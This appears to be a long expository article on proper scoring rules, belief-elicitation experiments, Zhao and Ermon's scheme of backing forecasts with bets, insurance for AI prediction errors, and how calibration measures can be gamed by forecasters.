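The scale of the penalties also affects the weights. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds up the original penalties, which are scaled so that a right answer always earns 1 point. With equal weight on every threshold, a right answer then earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q), which falls without limit as q approaches 1. The penalties at high thresholds dominate the sum, as they do on a test with mixed thresholds.

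### Comparing the rules

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a predictor is nearly certain.

| Stated confidence | Brier loss if right | Brier loss if wrong | Logarithmic loss if right | Logarithmic loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
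| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |

The Brier score gives a predictor very little reason to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. If it believes 99%, stating 99.9% raises its expected loss by only 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the increase from stating 80% when it believes 70%. Under the logarithmic score, stating 99.9% instead of 99% raises expected loss by 0.014, half the increase from stating 80% instead of 70%. The logarithmic score is therefore better when a user needs to tell a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

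But unlimited losses cause practical problems. Nobody can collect an infinite fine, and a predictor that was rightly 99.99% sure loses 9.2 points if the answer key is wrong. A designer can limit the loss to 4.6 points by accepting only reports between 1% and 99%. Predictors with more extreme beliefs then do best by reporting the nearest limit, and everyone else still does best by being honest.

Some rules punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. The Brier score treats them equally, since only the size of the error matters. Tan and colleagues' rule gives a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated probability. Under this rule, a predictor with a belief of 70% scores best on average by stating 70%. It loses an average of 0.022 points by stating 80% and 0.014 by stating 60%, so a predictor that misstates its belief does better to err on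 the low side.

Forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, need a rule that gives credit for near misses. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier losses for every question of the form "Will it be at most x degrees?"

Designers can also make a proper rule improper by adjusting its scores afterwards. Weather services often report a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecaster would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For skill scores based on the Brier score, the advantage from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so the problem matters mainly for short records.

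All smooth scoring rules give only weak incentives against reports close to the predictor's true belief. Overstating a 70% belief by ten points raises the expected Brier loss by 0.01, or one cent if the largest possible loss is a dollar. Overstating it by five points loses a quarter of a cent. Larger payments raise these amounts, but a designer with a fixed budget can strengthen the incentive at some thresholds only by weakening it at others. Suppose the report can change the score by at most one point, whether the answer is right or wrong. Moving the report from 0% to 100% gains the weighted sum of 1 − t over all thresholds t if the answer is right, and loses the weighted sum of t if it is wrong. Neither sum can exceed 1, and together they equal the total weight, so the total weight is at most 2. The Brier score uses all of this weight and spreads it evenly across the thresholds.

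### Rewarding the work behind a forecast

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their beliefs honestly, but it may not reward them enough to make research worthwhile. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance of happening, and an afternoon of research would move that belief to either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. If the score is 1 minus the Brier loss, an honest forecaster expects to score 0.75 without the research and 0.76 with it. If the payment is $100 times the score, the research raises the expected payment by $1.

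In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the rule that maximizes the gain from research when every score must lie between 0 and 1. The best rule puts all the weight on one threshold, the forecaster's starting belief, which turns the bowl-shaped curve into a V with its tip at that point. In the example, the designer would ask whether the event is more or less likely than 50% and pay 1 point for a correct guess. The forecaster expects 0.5 points without the research and 0.6 with it, so the afternoon of research now adds $10 to the expected payment.

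Like a penalty for wrong answers, this rule doesn't show the designer how confident the forecaster is. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule makes honest probabilities the only best report and barely reduces the reward for effort. A more serious problem is that the designer must know the forecaster's starting belief. With the tipping point at 50%, a forecaster who starts at 80% gains nothing from research that would move the belief to 70% or 90%, because neither result changes the guess. The Brier score rewards any research that might change the forecast. For a designer who does not know the starting belief, Li and colleagues prove a weak bound, that the Brier score's guaranteed reward for effort is at least 1/32 of what any other single rule can guarantee.

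Their work began with a practical problem in teaching. Students who mark one another's work learn more if they do it carefully, so a teacher may score each student's marks against the teacher's own. The natural method is to score every item on the marking sheet and average the scores. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no items, the student starts at 50% on each, and careful reading has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the right mark for each item. Careful reading then raises the average score by only 0.05. If the student can choose which item counts after reading the work, the gain is 0.33, because the student has a 65% chance of being certain of at least one item.

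Letting students choose which item is scored is effective when reading the work is a single task. If they can study each item separately, they might study only one. For this case, *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) proposes requiring several correct predictions instead of one.

The best rule also depends on how forecasters learn. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds that when evidence may arrive over time, the rule that produces the most effort is not always a simple prize for a correct guess. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) consider forecasters who can gather evidence indefinitely. They limit the expected score rather than each individual score, so they can include the logarithmic rule. Among smooth rules, the quadratic rule (usually the Brier score) is best when each new piece of evidence changes the forecast only slightly. The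 logarithmic rule is best when the forecaster tosses a biased coin repeatedly to estimate how often it lands heads.

### When people misreport under a proper rule

The proofs assume that predictors want the highest expected score. When the score is money, people who dislike risk may prefer a smaller but steadier payment. Suppose someone values money by its square root and receives a dollar minus the Brier loss. If they believe an event is 80% likely, they do best by stating about 74%, because moving towards 50% brings the two possible payments closer together. For years, economists used risk aversion to explain the cautious reports in their experiments.

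Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, remove the problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. The person wins if their squared error is smaller than a random number between 0 and 1, so someone who states 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and 36% if it does not. Because there are only two possible payments, anyone who wants the best overall chance of the prize should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. The binarized rule quickly became the preferred method in experimental economics.

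Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under the binarized scoring rule. They showed students a red urn and a blue urn and told them the chance that the computer would select the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%). They then asked the students to report that chance, with a prize of $8. Because the students had just been told the right answer, Danz and colleagues counted any other report as false. Each group had about 60 students and played ten rounds. Every group heard that honest reports would give the best chance of winning, but the groups differed in what else they learned about the payments.

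| What students learned beyond "honesty is best" | False reports, all rounds (%) | False reports when the chance was not 50% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact winning chances for every possible report | 41.5 | 52.8 |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5 | 39.8 |
| Nothing | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| A short description of the rule in words | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Winning chances after each round: rounds 1 and 2 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
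| Winning chances after each round: rounds 9 and 10 | 34.2 | 40.6 |

False reports were most common among the students who saw the exact winning chances but had no calculator. These reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they erred towards 50% more often than towards whichever of 0% or 100% was nearer. Confusion about the question cannot explain the difference, because students who saw no figures answered the same question much more accurately.

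The weak incentive near the truth probably contributes to this. When the chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time and a report of 70% wins 83% of the time. Reporting 70% therefore lowers the student's overall chance of winning by only one point, while raising the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance with either urn, and some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% for that reason. The calculator, which showed the overall chance of winning for each report, removed the pull towards 50%, but many reports were still false.

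Risk aversion does not seem to cause the false reports. Danz and colleagues measured each student's attitude to risk, and it did not predict false reports. They also tested a quadratic rule that paid money, where risk aversion should matter. Giving participants details of the payments again increased false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2%, and attitudes to risk were again not linked to false reports.

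Danz and colleagues tested the incentives without asking about beliefs by offering 162 people the same pairs of winning chances as plain lotteries. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. When the chance of red was 20%, half chose a pair closer to the one with equal chances.

The experiment is limited because researchers rarely ask people to report a probability they have just been told. But the students also revised their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn, and details of the payments pulled those answers towards 50% too. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirm the bias in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, though they reanalysed the original data and did not run a new experiment.

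The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Among participants who saw no payment details, men rated their chance of coming first 15 points higher than women with the same performance did, and this difference in confidence helped explain the gap in entry. Among those who saw the details, the difference in confidence was only 4 points, which was not statistically significant, and it explained none of the gap.

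### What a designer can do about it

The simplest remedy is to tell people truthfully that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, and leave out the figures. A short description in words did almost as well in the experiment, and people comfortable with mathematics can work out the rest from it. Danz and colleagues are rightly uneasy about hiding the figures, because if people are honest only when they can't see the incentives, the incentives aren't making them honest. The method also depends on trust, and it may stop working once people learn the payments from experience, as they did in the group that saw its winning chances after each round.

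A designer could also drop the payments. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which theoretically correct payment schemes did not always produce better data than simply asking. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, so whether payment helps may depend on the setting and on how much effort the question requires.

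Danz and colleagues prefer to ask for less precision in exchange for a stronger incentive. An experimenter can ask which outcome is most likely and pay for a correct answer, or ask only whether a belief is above the threshold that matters for the study. Someone who is 60% sure of an event cuts their chance of winning from 60% to 40% by betting against it. Under the binarized rule, stating 50% instead of 60% cuts it only from 76% to 75%. As in the rules for effort, concentrating the incentive at one threshold makes the choice there clear, but the designer no longer learns the exact probability.

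Designers can check whichever method they choose with the two tests that Danz and colleagues used. They can compare reports from people who know the payments in detail with reports from people who don't, to see whether knowing the details makes people more honest. They can also offer the payments as plain bets, to see whether most people choose the one that is best in theory.

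## Backing each forecast with a bet: Zhao and Ermon's mechanism

A scoring rule can penalize a forecaster for a bad forecast, but it doesn't compensate the person who acted on the forecast. In 2021, Zhao and Ermon designed a scheme that compensates this user. She bets against the forecaster at the odds implied by its forecast probability, and can choose the bet so that she ends up with the same amount whatever happens.

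Zhao and Ermon start from the view, which they trace to Bruno de Finetti's 1931 work, that believing an event has a given probability means being willing to bet on it at matching odds. Someone who thinks a coin is fair should accept a bet where they win $1 on heads and lose $1 on tails, if they care only about the average result and not about risk. Likewise, an airline that forecasts a 30% chance of delay should accept any bet that is fair at 30%.

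Alice, the passenger in the earlier example, gains $100 if her flight is on time and loses $100 if it is late. She expects to gain $40 if the chance of delay is 30%, but she can't tell whether 30% is right for her flight. Ermon Group describes the bet she should propose, in which the airline pays her $140 if the flight is late and she pays the airline $60 if it is on time. The airline has no reason to refuse, because under its own forecast it expects to pay out 0.3 × $140 = $42 and take in 0.7 × $60 = $42.

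| | Trip | Bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | +$100 | −$60 | +$40 |
| Late | −$100 | +$140 | +$40 |

Alice now has $40 either way, which is what she would expect if the forecast were correct.

Suppose the real chance of delay is 60%. Alice still gets her $40, but the airline loses 0.6 × $140 − 0.4 × $60 = $60 on average. Together they lose $20 on average, the same as Alice would have lost without the bet. The bet moves the cost of the bad forecast from Alice to the airline, but she still takes a flight that wouldn't be worth taking without the bet.

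### The general rule and its proof

The full scheme has four steps.

1. The forecaster states a probability μ that the event will happen and a half-width w, meaning that it believes the true probability p lies between μ − w and μ + w.
2. The user chooses what to do and picks a stake b, which can be positive or negative, up to a maximum size M.
3. The event happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0).
4. The forecaster pays the user b(y − μ) − |b|w. If this amount is negative, the user pays the forecaster.

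A positive stake therefore brings the user money if the event happens. (The signs in Zhao and Ermon's equations vary, so a reader comparing them with this rule may need to reverse some.)

The term |b|w protects a forecaster that is unsure of the probability. If it believes only that a coin has between a 40% and a 60% chance of heads, it should agree to win $6 on heads and lose $4 on tails, because on average it breaks even at 40% and gains at any higher probability. It should also accept the same bet with heads and tails exchanged. Zhao and Ermon prove that a bet has no expected loss for the forecaster at any probability in its interval if and only if, for some b, the bet never pays out more than b(y − μ) − |b|w. These are therefore the largest payments that the forecaster's stated beliefs commit it to.

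To fix her result, the user sets the stake equal to the difference the event makes to her. Let g₀ be her gain if the event does not happen and g₁ her gain if it does, and let b = g₀ − g₁. For Alice, b is 100 − (−100) = 200. Her gain before the bet is g₀ − by, which equals g₀ when y = 0 and g₁ when y = 1. Adding the payment gives

(g₀ − by) + b(y − μ) − |b|w = g₀ − bμ − |b|w.

The outcome y has cancelled out, and p does not appear, so she receives this amount even if the forecast is badly wrong.

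Without the bet, her expected gain would be g₀ − bm if the event's probability were m. The worst value of m in the forecaster's interval is μ + w when b is positive and μ − w when b is negative. In both cases, the worst expected gain is g₀ − bμ − |b|w, which is exactly what she gets with the bet. Zhao and Ermon state in Proposition 2 only that her expected gain, including the payment, lies somewhere in the forecast range. Their proof puts it at the bottom of the range, and the cancellation above shows that she gets this amount for certain, not just on average.

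If the airline forecasts 30% with w = 0.05, it pays Alice $130 if the flight is delayed, and she pays $70 otherwise. She ends up with $30 either way, which is what she would expect at a 35% chance of delay. The half-width therefore acts as an insurance premium of 200 × 0.05 = $10.

Stakes are negative when the user wants the event to happen. Zhao and Ermon give the example of a medical product that is worth $10 to a patient if it works and costs her $2 if it doesn't. The forecast gives it a 50% chance of working. Her stake is −2 − 10 = −12, so she pays $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it fails, which leaves her with $4 either way.

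The user can calculate the secured amount for each option and choose the largest. Alice gets nothing if she stays at home, so she should fly when 100 − 200(μ + w) is above zero, which means the top of the interval, μ + w, is below 50%. She needs to know only the forecast and her own gains, and she doesn't have to tell the airline what the conference is worth to her. She does have to put a dollar value on what she would miss, which is harder for a funeral than for a sale.

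### Saying "I don't know" with a wide interval

The forecaster cannot abstain in this scheme and earns nothing for admitting ignorance, so it can only widen its interval. With a forecast of 50% and a half-width close to 0.5, Alice's bet would pay her almost nothing if the flight were delayed and cost her almost $200 if it were on time. She would be left with about −$100 either way, which is her worst outcome, so she should stay at home or fly without the bet.

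The penalties in earlier sections give a predictor a reason to abstain when its confidence is below a chosen threshold. Here each user applies her own threshold to the interval. Alice's is 50%, but a passenger who would lose more from a delay might fly only if the top of the interval were below 10%.

*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (Judd, 2015) already contains much of the idea. Judd argues that forecasters who doubt their models should quote odds that add up to more than 1, as bookmakers do, and that the excess measures their doubt. He also shows how an "invested client", such as a road-gritting firm worried about frost, can bet to lock in its return. The two schemes match closely. With a forecast of 30% and a half-width of 0.05, a contract paying $1 for a delay costs 35 cents and one paying $1 for an on-time flight costs 75 cents. The prices add up to $1.10,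 which exceeds $1 by twice the half-width, and Judd's formula gives Alice the same $30.

The schemes differ in how the forecaster sets the margin. Judd calculates it from past observations, assuming that the forecaster has the right kind of model and is unsure only of its parameters. Zhao and Ermon adjust it according to how much money the forecaster has won or lost, without assuming anything about how outcomes arise.

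### How better-informed users can profit

Suppose Bob knows that a flight has a 40% chance of delay when the airline forecasts 30%. If the interval's half-width is zero, he gains an average of 10 cents per dollar staked, or $20 on a $200 stake, whether or not he plans to fly. In general, a user who knows p can expect to gain |b| × (|p − μ| − w), so the interval protects the forecaster only when it contains the true probability.

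A calibrated forecaster can still lose money on these bets. In the earlier example, the airline forecast a 30% chance of delay for all flights, when 40% of those from San Francisco and 20% of those from New York were late. If equal numbers of passengers from both cities stake $200, the airline loses an average of $20 on each San Francisco passenger, gains $20 on each New Yorker and breaks even. But New Yorkers who know their airport's record will find the insurance overpriced and may not buy it. If they don't, the airline loses an average of $20 on every bet, a problem insurers call adverse selection. Zhao and Ermon prove that a calibrated forecaster breaks even on average if users choose their stakes based only on the stated probability. That guarantee doesn't apply here because these passengers also take their airport into account.

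The forecaster therefore has to learn from its losses. Zhao and Ermon's algorithm can work with any forecasting program that produces a probability and a provisional half-width. In their version, one neural network estimates the probability and another the half-width that would bring each bet's result close to zero. The algorithm then adds a correction, λ, to the half-width. λ should rise if the forecaster has been losing money and fall if it has been making money. Zhao and Ermon aim for the forecaster to break even because one that makes a profit could have offered narrower intervals.

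The algorithm chooses λ as follows.

1. It divides the range of possible corrections, from −1 to 1, into equal bins and keeps a record of past bets for each bin.
2. For any bin, it can calculate the correction that would have made the recorded bets break even. This is their total loss before correction divided by their total stakes. If ten bets of $200 lost $100 between them, it is 100/2,000 = 0.05.
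3. It starts at the bin it used last, calculates that bin's break-even correction and moves to the bin that contains the result. It repeats this until it returns to a bin it has already visited.
4. The bins from there on form a loop. The algorithm picks one of them at random and uses its break-even correction. Often a bin's break-even correction lies inside the bin itself, in which case the loop has one member and there is nothing to randomise.
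5. When the outcome is known, it adds the new bet to the chosen bin's record.

Users see the interval before they bet, so they can stake a lot when it is narrow and stay out when it is wide. A single running average is therefore not enough, and Zhao and Ermon instead compare the algorithm's results with those of any rule that replaces each correction with another, such as "whenever you used 0.02, use 0.06 instead". The swap regret is how much better the best such rule would have done. Ordinary regret, which compares the results only with the best single correction for the whole period, is not enough for their proof.

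### What the guarantee is worth

Theorem 1 says that the forecaster's average loss per bet goes to zero, however users choose their stakes and however outcomes arise, provided no stake exceeds the maximum M. The last part of the proof is short. Let D be the total loss over T bets and S the total size of the stakes. The algorithm tries to minimise a sum in which each bet contributes its squared result divided by the size of its stake. Adding D/S to every half-width would have brought the total loss to zero and reduced this sum by D²/S. If R is the swap regret, no such change could have reduced the sum by more than R, so D² is at most R × S. Zhao and Ermon show that R grows no faster than √(T log T), and S is at most M × T. Dividing by T² gives

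(D/T)² ≤ constant × √(log T / T),

so the limit on the average loss shrinks like the fourth root of log T / T.

The limit on the average loss shrinks slowly as the number of bets grows. Leaving out the constant, the fourth root is 0.17 after ten thousand bets, 0.06 after a million and 0.02 after a hundred million. A hundred times as many bets reduce the limit to about a third.

The limit on the total loss grows at the same time, rising about 35-fold between ten thousand and a million bets. This is a worst case, and the actual losses may be far smaller. But Ermon Group's statement that the airline "has nothing to lose" is too strong, because a loss that shrinks toward zero as a share of turnover can still be a large and growing amount of money.

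Breaking even is also weak evidence that the forecasts are useful. A forecaster could set w to 1 whenever it had lost money overall and to −1 whenever it had not. A user can never win a bet at w = 1 or lose one at w = −1, so the forecaster's total loss or gain would never exceed 2M. This rule is absurd, but it reaches break-even faster than the theorem guarantees. The case for Zhao and Ermon's algorithm is that it makes modest corrections to a sensible forecast, and only experiments can show that its intervals stay narrow.

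Flight delays allow a simpler version. Without a bet, no passenger gains from a delay, so passengers need only positive stakes. A bet at 30% with a half-width of 0.05 is then identical to a bet at 35% with no interval, so the airline can adjust the probability directly instead of adding an interval. The published probability then becomes a price, and it depends on who buys. If only San Francisco passengers buy insurance and the forecasting program ignores the departure airport, the airline breaks even by quoting everyone 40%, which is correct for San Francisco but double the true probability for New York.

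In later work with other colleagues, Ermon kept the game against arbitrary outcomes but dropped the payments. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and nature, and gives conditions under which the forecaster can correctly estimate the average benefit of each action available to a user. This guarantee is again about averages, so it would not compensate Alice for one bad forecast.

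### The experiments

Zhao and Ermon simulated an airline using 2015 flight records for the largest American carrier in their data. They counted a flight as delayed if it arrived more than 20 minutes late. A small neural network predicted delays from the two airports and the scheduled time. For each flight they simulated 1,000 potential passengers. Each passenger valued the trip at up to $400 and the alternative at up to $200, and a delay cost them between about $10 and $1,600. The airline charged the highest price at which it could sell 300 tickets.

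There were three types of passengers. Naive passengers ignored the possibility of delay, trustful ones believed the airline's forecast, and cautious ones judged every option by its worst outcome. Only the cautious passengers bought insurance. Offering the bets increased both the airline's ticket revenue and the combined benefit to the airline and passengers. Ermon Group reports that revenue rose by around 10% even when only 20% of passengers were cautious.

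The size of this gain depends heavily on how the simulation defines caution. Suppose a trip is worth $300 to a passenger, a delay costs her $200, and her alternative is worth nothing. If the forecast chance of delay is 20% and she judges the flight by its worst outcome, she will pay up to $100 for a ticket. Insurance guarantees her $300 − 0.2 × $200 = $260 before the fare, so with it she will pay up to $260. Real passengers who dislike risk don't usually behave as if every flight will be late, and a passenger who preferred a safe $240 to a risky $260 would raise her price much less. The simulated passengers also insured only against their own losses, so the simulation didn't test the defence against people like Bob.

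A second set of tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Adult, a collection of census records. For MNIST, Zhao and Ermon gave the event a probability of 1/11 for an image of a 0, 2/11 for a 1, and so on up to 10/11 for a 9, so they knew the true probability for every image, which they could not know for flights. They generated 20 decision tasks for simulated users, some with random gains and losses and some in which certain groups had more at stake than others.

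Zhao and Ermon compared their algorithm with three alternatives: making no correction, minimising ordinary regret, and using whichever correction would have worked best on all past bets. The average betting loss typically approached zero faster with their algorithm, and with the alternatives it often did not settle at zero. The half-widths were mostly small and similar under all four methods, so the better protection did not come from wider intervals.

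The MNIST test also confirmed that calibration is not enough for individuals. Even after Zhao and Ermon recalibrated the forecasts, the expected loss that a forecast implied for a particular user was almost always wrong. With the bets included, the true expected loss always fell within the forecast range. The algebra guarantees this for any forecaster, so the real findings are the speed of convergence and the narrow intervals.

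### Does betting make the forecaster honest?

An airline might understate the chance of delay to sell tickets. Zhao and Ermon present the bets as a way for it to convey confidence in its figures. If it believes the chance is 30% but states 20%, it expects to lose 10 cents per dollar of stake, or $20 on Alice's bet. It takes this loss only on passengers who insure.

Suppose the lower figure sells five extra tickets at $100 each, and carrying the extra passengers costs nothing. The airline gains $500. If ten passengers stake $200 each, the false forecast costs the airline $200 in total and is still profitable. Honesty would pay better only if more than 25 passengers insured. A false forecast costs nothing if nobody insures, and in the simulation the trustful passengers never did, so an airline could have misled them without losing any money to them.

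The bets can also reward exaggeration. If the airline believes the chance of a delay is 30% but states 40%, it gains an average of $20 on every $200 stake, as any insurer does when it overcharges. Under the general scheme, Bob could take the other side with a negative stake and collect that gain himself. The delay insurance accepts only positive stakes, so only the risk of losing customers discourages overstatement. For an airline, that includes losing ticket sales, which would not concern a company that sold only forecasts and insurance.

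Under Zhao and Ermon's scheme, the most profitable report depends on who bets, how much they stake and what else the forecaster sells. The scheme is therefore not a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, under which an honest report is best for the forecaster whatever users do with it. A designer who wants honest reports could also pay the forecaster by a proper scoring rule, with payments large enough to outweigh the profit from misreporting.

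The bets protect insured users from dishonesty as fully as from error. If the airline states 20%, Alice can lock in 100 − 200 × 0.2 = $60 even if that figure is a lie or a mistake, provided the airline is able and willing to pay.

### Stakes, reserves and disputed outcomes

The limit on stakes protects the forecaster but leaves some users only partly insured. If the airline caps stakes at $100, Alice can insure only half of her $200 difference. With a forecast of 30% and no interval, she ends up with $70 if the flight is on time and −$30 if it is late.

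The limit has to apply to the stake b, not to the amount the user pays, because under Judd's rules a $1 bet on an event with odds of one in a thousand would win $999. In Judd's example of temperature forecasts for Heathrow airport, a better-informed challenger lost many bets against a forecaster who quoted odds with no margin, but won very large sums on the rare events. With b capped at 200, the forecaster cannot lose more than $200 on one bet, however unlikely the event.

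Users can get around a cap by opening several accounts, because five stakes of $200 pay the same as one of $1,000. The forecaster therefore has to check identities. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes a different scheme, in which forecasters stake money on their own forecasts. That scheme also caps each wager, and the paper examines whether a player can gain by using several identities.

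Theorem 1 does not cover how much money the forecaster needs in reserve. If 5,000 passengers each hold Alice's original bet and a storm delays all their flights, the airline owes $700,000 that day. It would have collected $300,000 if all the flights had been on time. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster sees the result of each bet before making the next forecast. An airline sells tickets weeks ahead, so it could accept thousands of bets affected by the same forecasting error before it saw the first loss.

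*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that a risk should meet for insurance to work. They include independent losses, a limit on the largest possible loss, and the absence of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. A cap on stakes limits the loss on each bet, but bad weather causes losses to occur together, and the scheme makes moral hazard worse than usual because it insures users completely. A patient who has fixed her result at $4 has no financial reason to take her pills on time. If her stake is larger than the difference the treatment makes to her, she is better off if it fails.

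The theorem still holds in this case because it allows for outcomes of any kind. If insured patients neglect their treatment, the algorithm will widen its intervals until the forecaster breaks even, but careful patients then pay for the careless ones. When the forecaster controls the outcome, the bet's effect on behavior can be useful. An airline that has taken Alice's bet is $200 better off if it gets her there on time, because it receives $60 instead of paying $140.

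The user and the forecaster must also agree on what happened. Under the simulation's definition, a flight that arrives 19 minutes late is on time. If those 19 minutes make Alice miss her conference, she loses the $100 ticket and owes the airline $60 on the bet, which leaves her worse off than if she had never insured. The proof assumes that the event in the contract is the one that determines her gain. A better cut-off could reduce the problem for flights, but whether a medical treatment "worked" is often a matter of judgement, and a third party would have to decide.

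### Guarantees on sale

Insurers already insure against wrong AI predictions, on simpler terms. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, wrote its first such policy in 2018 for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe the usual arrangement, in which an AI company promises its customers a certain level of performance and an insurer covers the penalties the company owes if the product falls short.

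The closest commercial match to Zhao and Ermon's scheme is probably a warranty from Barkr, a company that uses AI to value luxury goods offered as loan collateral. According to Munich Re's *aiSure* page, Barkr pays the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers Barkr's liability. A lender can then rely on a particular valuation without knowing whether the model is accurate for that kind of watch or handbag. Unlike in Zhao and Ermon's scheme, the lender does not choose a stake, and Barkr's promise concerns a price rather than a probability.

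Other policies pay out when a model misses an agreed target. Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, offers up to €15 million of cover with Munich Re. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of possible targets: valuing a property within 10% of its sale price, finding 95% of defects, or catching 98% of fraudulent transactions. The last two are promises about averages, which leave individual customers with the same difficulty Alice has with the airline's record. A model that catches 98.5% of frauds has met its target, so a customer who suffers badly from one it missed has no claim under that guarantee.

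A third kind of policy compares the model with a person. In an example from Munich Re, a bank replaces its property valuers with its own AI models, and the insurer covers losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. This comparison is close to what the bank wants to know, but it is easier to dispute than a percentage because somebody has to decide what a valuer would have said.

Under Zhao and Ermon's scheme, the forecaster pays for its own errors. When an insurer takes over those payments, as in these contracts, an AI company loses less by exaggerating its accuracy, so the insurer has a reason to check its claims. The Royal Gazette reports that underwriters need records comparing a model's past predictions with what happened to judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic, and Munich Re says that a model's quality and stability determine the premium. The Institute for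 Law & AI points out that warranties and proofs of insurance can help young companies signal quality to wary customers. The value of that signal depends on how well the insurer checks, and past records are a poor guide if the model is later used on different kinds of cases.

Adverse selection and linked losses affect this market too. A survey by the Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, suggests that firms that use generative AI heavily, or have already had serious incidents with it, are more interested in buying cover. Leung and colleagues are most concerned that many customers depend on the same underlying model, because one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. Mosaic's €15 million limit caps the payout on a single policy, much as M caps a single bet, but neither cap prevents many claims from arriving on the same day.

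Public information reveals more about what insurers offer than about what they pay out. Leung and colleagues warn that their survey of 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions records what insurers claim in public, and that the contract wording may be narrower. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND found no standalone AI policies in insurers' filings with American state regulators, and that most insurers' policies neither explicitly covered AI losses nor excluded them. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told the Royal Gazette that policies of this type have already led to claims, but the newspaper doesn't report how many or how often the insurer paid.

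## Certifying a forecaster's track record instead of paying out

Insuring every forecast requires reserves, limits on stakes and someone to settle disputes. It is cheaper to compare a forecaster's past forecasts with what happened, then publish the result or pay a bonus if the record is good. Alice would get no compensation if the forecast for her flight were badly wrong, so she would depend entirely on what the published figure measures.

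The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between that probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of forecasts. Suppose an airline gives 60 flights a 20% chance of delay and 15 of them (25%) are late. It gives another 40 flights a 50% chance, and 16 of them (40%) are late. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

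Many forecasters use too many different probabilities for an evaluator to check each one separately, so the evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares each bin's average forecast with how often the events in it happened. The number of bins can change the verdict. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration error of many versions of an image classifier with 5 bins and again with 2,000, and the relationship between calibration error and prediction quality reversed.

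### How to look calibrated

An airline whose flights are late 30% of the time can forecast a 30% chance of delay for every flight. Its calibration error will be close to zero, but passengers won't learn which flights to avoid.

A forecaster who knows more and reports it honestly can even get a worse result. Suppose 1,000 flights have chances of delay spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the evaluator uses ten equal bins. An honest forecaster who knows every chance exactly has about 100 flights in each bin, and luck alone produces an average gap of about 3 points. Someone who states 50% every time can expect a gap of about 1 point, because luck evens out more with all 1,000 flights in one bin. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that under the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases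 the error, whatever the outcomes.

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can also misstate today's probability to offset yesterday's miss. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-day example. Monday's weather is a coin flip, but the forecaster knows that Tuesday will be dry and Wednesday wet. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Monday, and it rains. By also saying 50% for Tuesday, despite knowing it will be dry, the forecaster makes the 50% forecasts look perfectly calibrated, because it rained on one of those two days.

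| | Monday (wet) | Tuesday (dry) | Wednesday (wet) | Calibration error | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Offsetting forecasts | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0.17 |

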